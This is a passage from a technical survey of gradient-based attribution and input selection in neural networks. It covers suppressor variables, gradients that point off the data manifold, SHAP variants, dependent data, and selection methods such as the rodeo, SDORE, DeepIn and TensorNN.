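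Putting the inputs on a common scale does not always help. Suppose ten sensors each record the signal, the disturbance and a little independent noise, while an eleventh, the suppressor, records only the disturbance. The best predictor of the signal roughly averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so each informative sensor has a slope of about 0.1 and the suppressor has a slope of about −1. If the signal and disturbance have equal variance, the suppressor's slope per standard deviation is still about seven times as large as that of any informative sensor.

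Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate instead needs accurate predictions, and the second sensor improves them.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated how several methods treat a suppressor in a two-class problem with correlated Gaussian noise. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, the suppressor's slope is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the slope of the informative input. With one of the paper's settings, $c = 0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the two slopes are almost equal in size. Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP also give the suppressor non-zero scores, as does permutation importance, which measures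 the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values.

The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. One is Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. For a linear model with weight vector $w$, this is the covariance matrix of the inputs times $w$. If signal and disturbance both have variance 1, the calculation for the two sensors is

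$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Haufe and colleagues note that, for a least-squares fit, the pattern is the covariance of each input with the outcome. An analyst can compute this covariance without training a model, so the pattern shows where the signal is but not how the model combines the inputs.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome on its own. This criterion fails for interactions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin tosses with values of +1 and −1 and the outcome is $x_1x_2$, neither toss is associated with the outcome, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear cases need a clearer definition of importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of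 Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern approach to such cases by fitting a linear model to the network around one input and converting the linear model's weights into a pattern. The paper reports fewer false positives on a synthetic benchmark.

A good defence of the gradient here is that it correctly describes how the prediction uses $x_2$, which an engineer may need to know. If the second sensor failed and returned only zeros, the prediction would become signal plus disturbance. Dropping $x_2$ because it is unrelated to the outcome would also make the prediction less accurate. If signal and disturbance are Gaussian, each with variance 1, the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5.

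However, the engineer cannot tell from the slope whether the network will work elsewhere. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts suppressors with shortcuts, which are features such as a hospital's watermark that happen to predict the outcome in the training data. Both can have large slopes. If the heartbeat disappears from both sensors, $x_1 - x_2$ still equals the signal, but a network that relies on a watermark may fail once the watermark is gone.

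It is unclear how often suppressors distort attributions in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

### Slopes that point off the data

When two inputs are exact copies, all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Similarly, many researchers believe that natural images lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface changes a photograph into another realistic photograph, while moving off it produces an image that never occurs in the data.

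The data determine slopes only along such a surface. Suppose that all inputs lie on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$ and that the average outcome is $x_1$. For any number $c$, the function

$$\hat f(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$$

predicts perfectly on the circle, because the bracket is zero there. At the point $(0, 1)$ its gradient is $(1, 2c)$. The slope along the circle is 1 for every $c$, but the slope perpendicular to it can be anything, and data on the circle cannot reveal which value is right. For a scientist there is no right value, since $f_0$ is undefined off the circle.

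In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a network's gradient lies along the surface the data lie on. They needed data on a known surface, so they trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits. This network compresses each image into ten numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The researchers then used the decoder to generate new digits. These digits lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels, and the decoder's derivatives give the directions along the surface at every image.

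For each attribution, Bordt and colleagues divided the length of its projection onto these directions by its total length. Squaring the average fraction gives a rough idea of the share of the attribution's energy on the surface:

| Attribution | Average fraction along the surface | Approximate share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
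| Gradient times input, standard training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

With standard training, the network classified more than 99% of test digits correctly, but about 90% of its gradient's energy was in directions that the data do not determine. At the start of training, the gradient was no better aligned than a random vector. Its alignment improved quickly, then deteriorated as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause mistakes, prevented this deterioration.

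Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input were better aligned than the plain gradient on all six datasets that Bordt and colleagues tested. This may not make them better estimates of the slope along the surface. Gradient times input gives black pixels a score of zero, which could improve the alignment regardless of what the network has learned.

High accuracy does not guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem in which a wide two-layer network makes no errors on new data, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the surface for almost half of the inputs. The problem is artificial, but the results on the digits suggest that poor alignment also occurs in less artificial problems.

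They propose alignment as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a meaningful explanation, since a random vector along the surface is aligned but has no connection to the network. Alignment is also not necessary for every purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a network reacts to a faulty camera needs the slopes off the surface, because faults produce unnatural images.

Projecting the gradient onto the surface removes the undetermined part, but the scores for single inputs then depend on the units. For two copied inputs, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(100, -99)$ both become $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the analyst records the first input in centimetres and the second in millimetres, the projection of $(1, 0)$ becomes about $(0.01, 0.1)$. The first input then accounts for 1% of the effect of a one-centimetre step, and the second for 99%. The data determine only the total effect of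 moving along the line, which is the same in both cases.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Classifiers have a further ambiguity that does not depend on where the data lie. The network first computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to the gradient of every score. For example, if two classes have scores $x_1$ and 0, the gradient of the first score is $(1, 0)$. Adding $5x_2$ to both scores changes this gradient to $(1, 5)$, although the probabilities still do not depend on $x_2$.

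The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so no amount of data determines $g$. This affects many of the maps described so far, since Simonyan and colleagues and Woerl and colleagues both differentiated raw scores. Some of the variation Woerl and colleagues found between retrained networks could be variation in $g$, which does not affect any prediction.

Training partly limits the problem. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, so the average of these weights over the classes stays at its random starting value. The average class score is a random combination of the last hidden layer's outputs, and its gradient is part of every class's map. With many classes, the starting values largely average out, and weight decay shrinks what remains.

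The log odds, $\log\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$, depend only on the probabilities, so differentiating them avoids the ambiguity. Their gradient is $\nabla p_i / \big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)$, which points in the same direction as $\nabla p_i$ but need not vanish when the network is confident. This also avoids the problem that led Woerl and colleagues to use raw scores.

The gradients of raw scores often highlight recognisable objects, which is surprising if the scores are so arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a score may behave like the logarithm of the density of images in its class. Its gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class, and would reflect even features that all the classes share and that don't help to distinguish them.

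To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the scores behave either more like log densities or less like them. They used the gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced these with the average colour, and measured how much accuracy an ordinary network lost. Gradients from the density-matched network identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

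Smoothness could also explain this result. A penalty on the size of the gradient worked well too, although it does not explicitly match densities. In a separate test of how well the scores captured typical images, an independent classifier recognised 80% of the images generated with the gradient penalty, 73% with density matching and 59% with the ordinary network. Both penalties reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 76.6% for the gradient penalty and to 72.2% for density matching.

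### True to the model or true to the data

A gradient holds all other inputs fixed, even if they never stay fixed in reality. The alternative is to let the other inputs vary as they usually do. For a single input, this means taking the slope of $E[Y \mid X_j = x_j]$, the average outcome among all cases with that value of $x_j$. The two slopes can be very different. In the table, all inputs have mean 0, and signal and disturbance are Gaussian with variance 1:

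| Regression function and inputs | Slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$, other input fixed | Slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$, other input varies as in the data |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, with $x_2$ correlated at 0.99 (Gaussian, variance 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.99 |
| $x_1 - x_2$, with $x_2$ a suppressor | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| $x_1x_2$, with independent inputs | $x_2$ and $x_1$ | 0 and 0 |

Günther and colleagues describe two versions of SHAP. Interventional SHAP averages the prediction over the other features' overall distribution, while observational SHAP averages it over the values that usually accompany the fixed features. Suppose the signal is 1 and the disturbance is −1, so that the sensors read 0 and −1 and the prediction is 1. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the suppressor, while observational SHAP gives each sensor 0.5. Observational SHAP therefore still credits the suppressor, as Wilming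 and colleagues also found. It can even credit an input that the network does not use. If $\hat f(x) = x_1$ and a second input has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$, the second input gets almost half the credit when both inputs have the same value.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. A loan applicant wants to know why the model rejected the application, so an input the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease wants to learn about the data and may prefer to see every gene that carries the information.

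The biologist can also spread credit across correlated inputs by choosing a different model. In the paper's experiment on gene activity, observational SHAP found more of the true features when the model was a lasso regression, which tends to use only a few inputs. Interventional SHAP found more of them with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated inputs, than with the lasso. An analyst who uses gradients can try the same approach, but the result then depends on the penalty as well as the data.

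Neither reading is causal without further assumptions. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. With blood pressure fixed, the slope for the drug is zero even though the drug works. Letting blood pressure vary would reveal the benefit if doctors had assigned the drug at random. But if they gave it mainly to the sickest patients, the drug might appear to cause strokes, and the analyst would have to hold illness severity fixed to correct this. The choice of which inputs to hold fixed therefore depends on what causes what, and the analyst cannot learn that from the network's predictions.

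Suppressors are an especially clear case, because lowering the second sensor's reading by hand raises the prediction but leaves the signal unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would reverse a decision, may recommend changing suppressors even though this doesn't affect the real outcome.

### Repeated patients, video frames and time series

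Most of the error formulas so far assume independent observations. Ten scans of one patient usually contain less information than one scan each of ten patients, because whatever is unusual about the one patient affects all ten scans. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same accuracy as the dependent data.

For the slope of a linear model with one input, the loss depends on how strongly both the input and the noise are correlated within a patient. Let $r_x$ and $r_e$ be these correlations and let each patient contribute $m$ scans. Averaging over patients no longer cancels the noise as fast, and the variance of the slope grows by a factor of

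$$1 + (m-1)\,r_x r_e.$$

With 1,000 patients, ten scans each, $r_x = 0.9$ and $r_e = 0.5$, the factor is about 5, so the 10,000 scans are about as informative as 2,000 independent ones. If both correlations are 1, they are only as informative as 1,000. But if the input varies freely between scans of the same patient, as the camera's exposure might, $r_x$ is zero and the scans are as informative as 10,000 independent ones.

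In a time series, the correlation usually fades with distance. If the correlation between observations $t$ steps apart is $a^t$ for the input and $b^t$ for the noise, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1 + ab}{1 - ab}$$

in a long series. For $a = b = 0.9$ the factor is about 9.5. Video frames change more slowly. For $a = b = 0.99$ the factor is about 100, so 10,000 frames, or less than seven minutes of film at 25 frames per second, are worth about 100 independent images.

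Retraining the network on the same data would not reveal this problem, and an ordinary accuracy test may not either. If an engineer assigns scans to the training and test sets at random, most patients appear in both, and a network that has memorised the patients will be more accurate on the test set than on new patients. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set avoids this.

Recent theory shows that some kinds of dependence do not slow the convergence of a network's predictions. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* considers sequences in which the dependence fades exponentially. Its measure of dependence, the β-mixing coefficient $\beta_t$, is the largest average amount by which knowing everything up to some time can change the probabilities of events $t$ steps later. The paper requires

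$$\beta_t \le c_1 e^{-c_2 t}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Under this condition, a network of the unusual kind described earlier, trained by gradient descent, has a mean squared prediction error of at most a constant times

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon > 0$. This is the same rate as for independent data. The result does not contradict the losses calculated above. Dividing the sample size by 10 or 100 changes the constant in front of the rate but not the exponent.

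Repeated scans can satisfy the condition if the number per patient stays limited as the number of patients grows, because scans far enough apart in the list then come from different, independent patients. Adding more and more frames from the same 20 patients would not satisfy it. The theorem also requires all observations to have the same distribution, which rules out a series with a trend. The new case must be independent of the training data, so it could be a scan from a new patient but not the next frame of a training video.

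The theorem covers predictions, not gradients. It also averages the error over the input distribution, so if the data lie on a surface, the network's behaviour off the surface does not affect that average. Even along the surface, accurate slopes would require a limit on curvature.

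## Can gradients identify the few inputs that matter?

A scientist with hundreds of measurements per patient may want to know only which ones the outcome depends on. If just $d^*$ of the $d$ inputs are relevant, finding them also makes slopes easier to estimate, because $d^*$ can then replace $d$ in the convergence rates. A measurement can be relevant even if its slope is zero for one patient, so gradient-based selection methods summarise the slopes over the whole population.

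### Why the slopes have to be squared

The plain average of the slopes can be zero for a relevant input. If $f_0(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope $2x$ is negative on the left and positive on the right, and the two halves cancel. Squaring prevents this. The mean squared slope of input $j$ is

$$m_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}(X)\right)^2\right],$$

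which is 4/3 in this example. Interactions cancel in the same way. For $f_0 = x_1x_2$ with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, both average slopes are 0 but both mean squared slopes are 1.

If an input is irrelevant, its mean squared slope is zero. A relevant input can also have a mean squared slope of zero when the data have gaps. Suppose $x$ always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the average outcome is 0 in the lower range and 1 in the upper range. The slope is zero at every $x$ that occurs, although $x$ determines the average outcome.

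If a smooth $f_0$ has zero slope in $x_j$ everywhere, it does not depend on $x_j$, provided that the inputs have positive density throughout a region and every line parallel to the $x_j$ axis that crosses this region does so in one unbroken stretch. A box or a ball meets this condition. A connected region is not enough. In a U-shaped region, for example, $f_0$ could be zero in the left arm and the base but increase with height in the right arm. Its horizontal slope would be zero everywhere, but its values in the two arms would differ at the same height. Ding and colleagues assume only a connected region, but they avoid this problem by defining a relevant input as one with a non-zero mean squared slope.

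A large mean squared slope does not imply a large effect. Comminges and Dalalyan (2011), in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection*, measure relevance without slopes. For inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, they use

$$Q_j = \int \left(f_0(x) - \int_0^1 f_0(x)\,dx_j\right)^2 dx,$$

which is the variance of $f_0$ when only $x_j$ changes, averaged over the other inputs. If $f_0$ is periodic, their formulas imply that $m_j$ is at least $4\pi^2 Q_j$, or about 39 times $Q_j$. An input with a large effect must therefore have steep slopes somewhere. But the sine wave from the first section has a mean squared slope of 5,000 and adds only 0.00005 to the variance. Like the gradient itself, the mean squared slope also depends on the input's units, whereas $Q_j$ does not.

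### Why an average slope needs less data

Let $q$ be the density of the inputs, and suppose that it falls to zero at the edge of their region. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from $f_0$ to $q$:

$$E\left[\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}\,q\,dx = -\int f_0\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_j}\,dx = -E\left[Y\,\frac{\partial \log q}{\partial x_j}(X)\right].$$

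The last step replaces $f_0(X)$ with $Y$, which has the same mean given $X$. The right-hand side contains no slope of $f_0$, so an analyst who knows $q$ can estimate it by averaging a product over the $n$ observations. If the product has finite variance, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of inputs.

For independent standard normal inputs, $-\partial \log q/\partial x_j$ is $x_j$, so the average slope is $E[YX_j]$. With $f_0(x) = x_1$, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 10,000 observations, the estimated slope for the first input has a standard error of 0.014, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand. By comparison, the undetectable bump behind Stone's lower bound had a slope of 0.52 for ten inputs and the same number of observations.

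The noise cancels because each outcome affects the slopes on both sides of it in opposite directions. For evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the average of all the difference quotients between neighbours is

$$\frac{Y_n - Y_1}{x_n - x_1}.$$

With the same noise, the average has a standard deviation of 0.14, however noisy the individual quotients are. More data do not reduce it, because the average depends on only two outcomes. The inputs here have constant density up to the edges, which violates the condition on $q$. The analyst can fix this by giving slopes near the edges less weight. With weights of $6x(1-x)$, every outcome contributes to the estimate, and the standard deviation due to noise falls to about $0.35/\sqrt n$.

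In practice the analyst rarely knows $q$, and estimating it brings back the curse of dimensionality. One way to avoid dividing by small densities is to weight each slope by $q$, which gives

$$E\left[q\,\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}\right] = -2\,E\left[Y\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_j}(X)\right].$$

If the slope of $q$ has $p$ bounded derivatives, estimating it with a suitable kernel of width $h$ adds a bias of order $h^p$ and extra noise of order $1/(n h^{(d+2)/2})$. Both can be smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ only if $p > (d+2)/2$. With ten inputs, the slope must have more than six bounded derivatives.

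The identity also bounds the error in a network's average gradient. If no prediction is off by more than $\delta$, the average gradient with respect to $x_j$ is off by at most $\delta$ times the average size of $\partial \log q/\partial x_j$. For standard normal inputs this bound is about $0.8\,\delta$, however much the gradient varies from point to point. The bound for SmoothGrad has the same constant because SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over added noise instead of over the population.

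### Squared slopes are harder

Errors do not cancel in the mean squared slope, because squaring makes them positive. Even an irrelevant input therefore gets a positive score, and a fine wiggle in the network's fitted function can make that score very large.

An analyst can subtract the part that noise adds. Comminges and Dalalyan do this for $Q_j$ in an idealised model with evenly spread inputs. They write $f_0$ as a sum of waves and assume that the data give the coefficient $\theta_k$ of each wave with independent noise of variance $1/n$. On average, the square of the noisy coefficient $y_k$ exceeds $\theta_k^2$ by $1/n$, so they add up $y_k^2 - 1/n$ over all waves that involve input $j$, up to a frequency limit.

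The same correction works for slopes, because for periodic functions

$$m_j = 4\pi^2\sum_k k_j^2\,\theta_k^2,$$

where $k_j$ is the frequency of the wave in input $j$. With a frequency limit of $F$, the missing waves contribute a bias of order $F^{-2(s-1)}$, and the squared noise contributes an error of order $F^{(d+4)/2}/n$. Both can be as small as $1/\sqrt n$ if $s \ge 2 + d/4$, which is 4.5 for ten inputs. For less smooth functions, the best balance gives an error of order

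$$n^{-4(s-1)/(d+4s)}.$$

With $s = 2$, ten inputs and a million observations, this is about 0.05, ignoring constants. By Stone's rate, the squared error of a slope at a single point is about 0.14. Averaging therefore reduces the error for squared slopes too, but less than it does for unsquared slopes.

### Directions instead of single inputs

The outcome may depend on only a few combinations of inputs, although every input is relevant. The gradient outer-product matrix can reveal this:

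$$M = E\big[\nabla f_0(X)\,\nabla f_0(X)^\top\big].$$

Its diagonal contains the mean squared slopes. For any direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top M v$ is the mean squared slope in that direction. Take $f_0 = (x_1+x_2)^2$ with independent standard normal inputs. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal shows that both inputs are relevant, and the zero eigenvalue in the direction $(1,-1)$ shows that only their sum matters. The average gradient is zero in this example, so it would not have revealed either fact.

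In general, if $f_0(x) = g(Tx)$ for a matrix $T$ with $r$ rows, every gradient is a combination of those rows, so $M$ has at most $r$ non-zero eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors are the relevant directions. In *Rodeo*, Lafferty and Wasserman (2008) cite methods that estimate these directions with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ under certain conditions, but note that these methods do not give the best estimate of $f_0$ itself.

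The matrix also helps to describe feature learning, the process by which a network's layers come to respond to some directions in the data and ignore others. Let $W$ be the weights of the first layer and $u(x)$ the slope of the output with respect to that layer's signals. The input gradient is then $W^\top u(x)$, and the network's own outer-product matrix is

$$\hat M = W^\top E\big[u(X)u(X)^\top\big]W.$$

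If the first layer ignores a direction, $\hat M$ is zero in that direction. Weight decay gives a partial converse. Suppose that training minimises half the mean squared error plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ and stops where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying that condition by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\big)\,\nabla \hat f(X_i)\,X_i^\top.$$

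If a trained network satisfies this equation and its output is flat in some direction at every training input, the right-hand side is zero in that direction, so the first-layer weights must have no component along it. The directions the first layer does use may still include noise, because $\hat M$ is computed from $\hat f$ and not from $f_0$.

### Selecting inputs around one point

Lafferty and Wasserman's method, the rodeo, selects inputs while it estimates $f_0$ at a single point $x$:

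1. Fit a local linear regression around $x$ with a wide window for every input.
2. For each input, calculate how quickly the estimate of $f_0(x)$ changes as the window for that input narrows.
3. If the change is more than $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times its standard error, narrow that window by a fixed factor. Otherwise, leave the window as it is from now on.
4. Repeat until no window needs narrowing.

The rodeo keeps wide windows for irrelevant inputs, so the final fit averages over those inputs and loses few observations. Its derivatives are with respect to window width, not the input. They respond to the curvature of $f_0$, because a straight line fits a linear function equally well in a wide window and a narrow one. The basic method can therefore fail to separate relevant from irrelevant inputs if $f_0$ is linear. Lafferty and Wasserman suggest fitting a linear lasso first and running the rodeo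 on the residuals.

The theorem assumes evenly spread inputs, a fixed number $d^*$ of relevant inputs and, at $x$, a second derivative in each relevant input that stays away from zero. With probability tending to 1, every irrelevant input then keeps its wide window. The squared error of the estimated value is close to $n^{-4/(4+d^*)}$, almost as good as if the relevant inputs were known in advance. The total number of inputs may grow only as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$, which is about five for a million observations, ignoring constants.

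In practice the method can cope with more inputs than that. In one simulation with 20 inputs and 750 observations, it narrowed the windows of the two relevant inputs and left the others wide. Lafferty and Wasserman also tested a greedy variant on a function that defeats linear selection,

$$Y = (X_1 - \tfrac12)^2 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + \text{noise},$$

with ten inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first input is uncorrelated with the outcome, and its average slope is zero. The greedy rodeo picked it fifth, straight after the four linear inputs, in 72 of 100 runs. Least angle regression, a stepwise linear method, did so in about a quarter of runs.

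To select inputs for the whole population, Lafferty and Wasserman combine the results from several points. They square the results first because the second derivative can change sign between points, which would make the results cancel.

### How many inputs can there be?

Comminges and Dalalyan study when any method could identify the relevant inputs. With $d$ inputs, $n$ samples, and a fixed number of relevant inputs, this is possible when $\log d$ is below a certain fraction of $n$ and impossible when it is above a larger fraction. The number of inputs can therefore grow exponentially with the sample size, as in linear regression.

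The logarithm comes from the size of the largest noise value. Among $d$ independent standard normal variables, the largest is typically about $\sqrt{2\log d}$, which is 3.0 for 100 inputs and 5.3 for a million. A threshold less than twice as high is therefore enough to screen out ten thousand times as many irrelevant inputs.

The number of relevant inputs, $d^*$, is much more restricted. If it grows with the sample size $n$, and $d$ grows no faster than a power of $n$, then $d^*$ can be at most of order $\log n$, whereas in linear regression it could be almost as large as $n$. The limit is stricter here because a nonlinear function of $d^*$ inputs can spread its variation over a number of waves that grows exponentially with $d^*$, and the data then contain too little information about each wave.

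These limits describe what is statistically possible, not what an analyst can compute. The procedure in the proof examines every set of up to $d^*$ inputs. With 100 inputs and $d^* = 5$, there are about 75 million sets of size five alone. The procedure also uses constants that describe the unknown function. Comminges and Dalalyan say they designed it to prove that selection is possible, not for practical use.

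### Penalties on slopes

*Nonparametric sparsity and regularization* (2012) takes a more practical approach, which is to fit a kernel model with a sparsity penalty built from its partial derivatives. The form of such a penalty matters. Suppose that the data suggest a slope of $a$ and the analyst minimises $(b-a)^2$ plus a penalty on the fitted slope $b$. A squared penalty $\lambda b^2$ gives $b = a/(1+\lambda)$, which is never exactly zero unless $a$ is. The penalty $\lambda|b|$ gives exactly zero whenever $|a| \le \lambda/2$. To remove whole inputs from a nonlinear model, an analyst can penalise the sum of the root mean square slopes,

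$$\sum_{j=1}^d \left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X_i)\right)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

which treats all the slopes of one input as a group.

The paper proves that its method is a "safe filter", meaning it does not discard relevant inputs. Ding and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only one kind of mistake, so a method that kept every input would also satisfy it.

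SDORE, the network method from Ding and colleagues, uses the squared penalty. If $f_0$ depends on only $d^*$ inputs, $d^*$ replaces $d$ in their bound on the mean squared slope error, which becomes $n^{-s/(d^*+4s)}$ up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million observations and $s = 2$ is about 0.22 with ten relevant inputs and 0.06 with two. With two relevant inputs, about 2,200 observations would give 0.22.

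To get this rate, the analyst has to choose the network size and the penalty according to $d^*$, and so must know how many inputs are relevant, but not which ones.

Ding and colleagues also state that, with probability tending to 1, the inputs with non-zero slopes in the fitted network are exactly the relevant ones. Their proof shows something weaker, that the slopes of irrelevant inputs tend to zero. A slope of $1/n$, for example, tends to zero but never equals it, and the squared penalty does not produce exact zeros. An analyst therefore needs a cut-off to select the right inputs. If every estimated root mean square slope is within $\tau$ of its true value, and the true value for every relevant input is above $2\tau$, then the relevant inputs are exactly those with estimates above $\tau$.

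Their experiments do use cut-offs. In one, the outcome was the sum of the products of every pair of the first four inputs, plus noise, and the other 16 inputs were irrelevant. The true mean squared slope is 2.5 for each of the first four inputs and 0 for the rest. With only 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, SDORE gave the first four clearly larger slopes than the others, while an ordinary least-squares network also ranked the ninth input as relevant. The cut-off was the 75% quantile of the slopes, which selects about a quarter of the inputs whatever their slopes are. When there is no clear gap, Ding and colleagues suggest adding inputs in order of their mean squared slopes until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

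In another experiment, the four relevant inputs ranged from 0 to 1 and the six irrelevant ones only from 0 to 0.05. The data contain little information about the slope in an input that barely varies, so the least-squares network got the irrelevant inputs' slopes wrong. SDORE's penalty pushed these slopes towards their true value of zero. But it would also shrink the slope of a relevant input that happened to vary little in the sample.

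### Signals too weak to detect

No selection method can find an input whose effect is too small for the sample. Suppose an input contributes $a x_j$ to the outcome, and both $x_j$ and the noise have variance 1. The estimate of $a$ then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and an effect of that size is as hard to tell from zero as the bump in Stone's proof. With many candidate inputs, the threshold for selecting one has to be higher. For 1,000 inputs and 10,000 observations, the largest estimate among inputs with no effect is about 0.037, so an input with an effect of 0.02 would not stand out from them.

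Theorems on selection consistency, the property that the selected set equals the true set with probability tending to 1, deal with this in two ways. Some, like that of Ding and colleagues, consider a fixed $f_0$. Every relevant input then has a fixed mean squared slope, which a large enough sample will reveal. The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rate for selection.

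Other theorems assume a minimum signal. Comminges and Dalalyan require $Q_j \ge \kappa > 0$ for every relevant input. Their theorem does not guarantee that a relevant input with a smaller $Q_j$ will be found. If an input is not selected, its effect is therefore either absent or below the detection limit, which depends on the noise, the sample size, the number of candidates and the dependence between inputs.

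### A sparse map without a sparse function

A saliency map with only a few bright pixels does not establish that few inputs matter overall, because the relevant pixels can be different in every image. For example, let $f_0(x)$ be the brightness of the brightest of $d$ pixels, and suppose that each pixel is equally likely to be the brightest. The gradient at any image is 1 for one pixel and 0 for all the others, so every map is as sparse as possible. Yet every pixel is relevant, with a mean squared slope of $1/d$, so $d^* = d$. The function does not depend on only a few directions either, because the gradient outer-product matrix is the identity matrix divided by $d$, which has no zero eigenvalue.

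When an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, every pixel matters in some photographs. Theorems that replace the number of inputs, $d$, with the number that matter, $d^*$, then give no improvement, even if each map highlights only a small object. The assumption that only a few inputs matter is more plausible for tables, where a column always holds the same measurement.

Selecting inputs at one point can miss inputs that matter elsewhere. Lafferty and Wasserman tested the rodeo on functions including $f_0 = 5x_1^2x_2^2$, whose second derivative in $x_1$ is $10x_2^2$. This derivative is zero wherever $x_2 = 0$, so the method has no signal there for detecting $x_1$.

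### Network selectors from 2026

Several recent methods build input selection into the network instead of inspecting its gradients afterwards. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents DeepIn, which puts a square matrix $B$ in front of the network $g$, so that the prediction is $g(Bx)$. DeepIn penalises whole rows and columns of $B$. A column of zeros removes an input, so the slope in that input is exactly zero everywhere, and a row of zeros removes a combination of inputs.

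Tan and colleagues argue that single inputs often have weak effects but act together, so a method that looks only for a few strong inputs would miss them. DeepIn can keep many inputs if they act through a few combinations. The rows of $B$ are not unique, because the first layer of $g$ can undo any invertible mixing of them. Such mixing does not change which columns are zero, so it does not affect which inputs are selected.

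The theorem for DeepIn allows the number of inputs to grow almost exponentially with $n$, but its minimum-signal condition is demanding because it applies to every non-zero row and column of $B$ and to every non-zero weight in the smallest adequate network. The theorem also requires, roughly, that the penalties on the irrelevant parts of the fitted network be either zero or larger than a certain amount. This rules out by assumption the small leftover slopes that complicate the proof for SDORE.

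*A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, TensorNN, for images and other data arranged in grids. TensorNN multiplies the image by a few learned patterns and passes only the resulting numbers to a network. Each pattern must have low rank, meaning it is a sum of a few products of a row profile and a column profile. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, a rank-3 pattern has 171 parameters instead of 784. The restriction suits blocks and stripes better than diagonal lines, since a thin diagonal across the whole image has rank 28.

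TensorNN's selection theorem concerns the number of patterns, $K^*$, not which individual pixels matter. Its bound on prediction error depends on $K^*$ in the exponent and only logarithmically on the number of pixels. The bound does not cover gradients, and the network uses ReLUs. In an experiment with photographs of smiling faces, the patterns highlighted the mouth, cheeks and eyes. Both DeepIn and TensorNN learn one set of patterns for the whole dataset, so a highlighted region can correspond to a mouth only if mouths are in roughly the same place in every photograph.

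*SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) does not use gradients. It trains a network once on many synthetic datasets whose relevant inputs are known. Given a new dataset, the network takes a fraction of a second to estimate the probability that each input is relevant. It then predicts from selected inputs only, so the others cannot influence its predictions.

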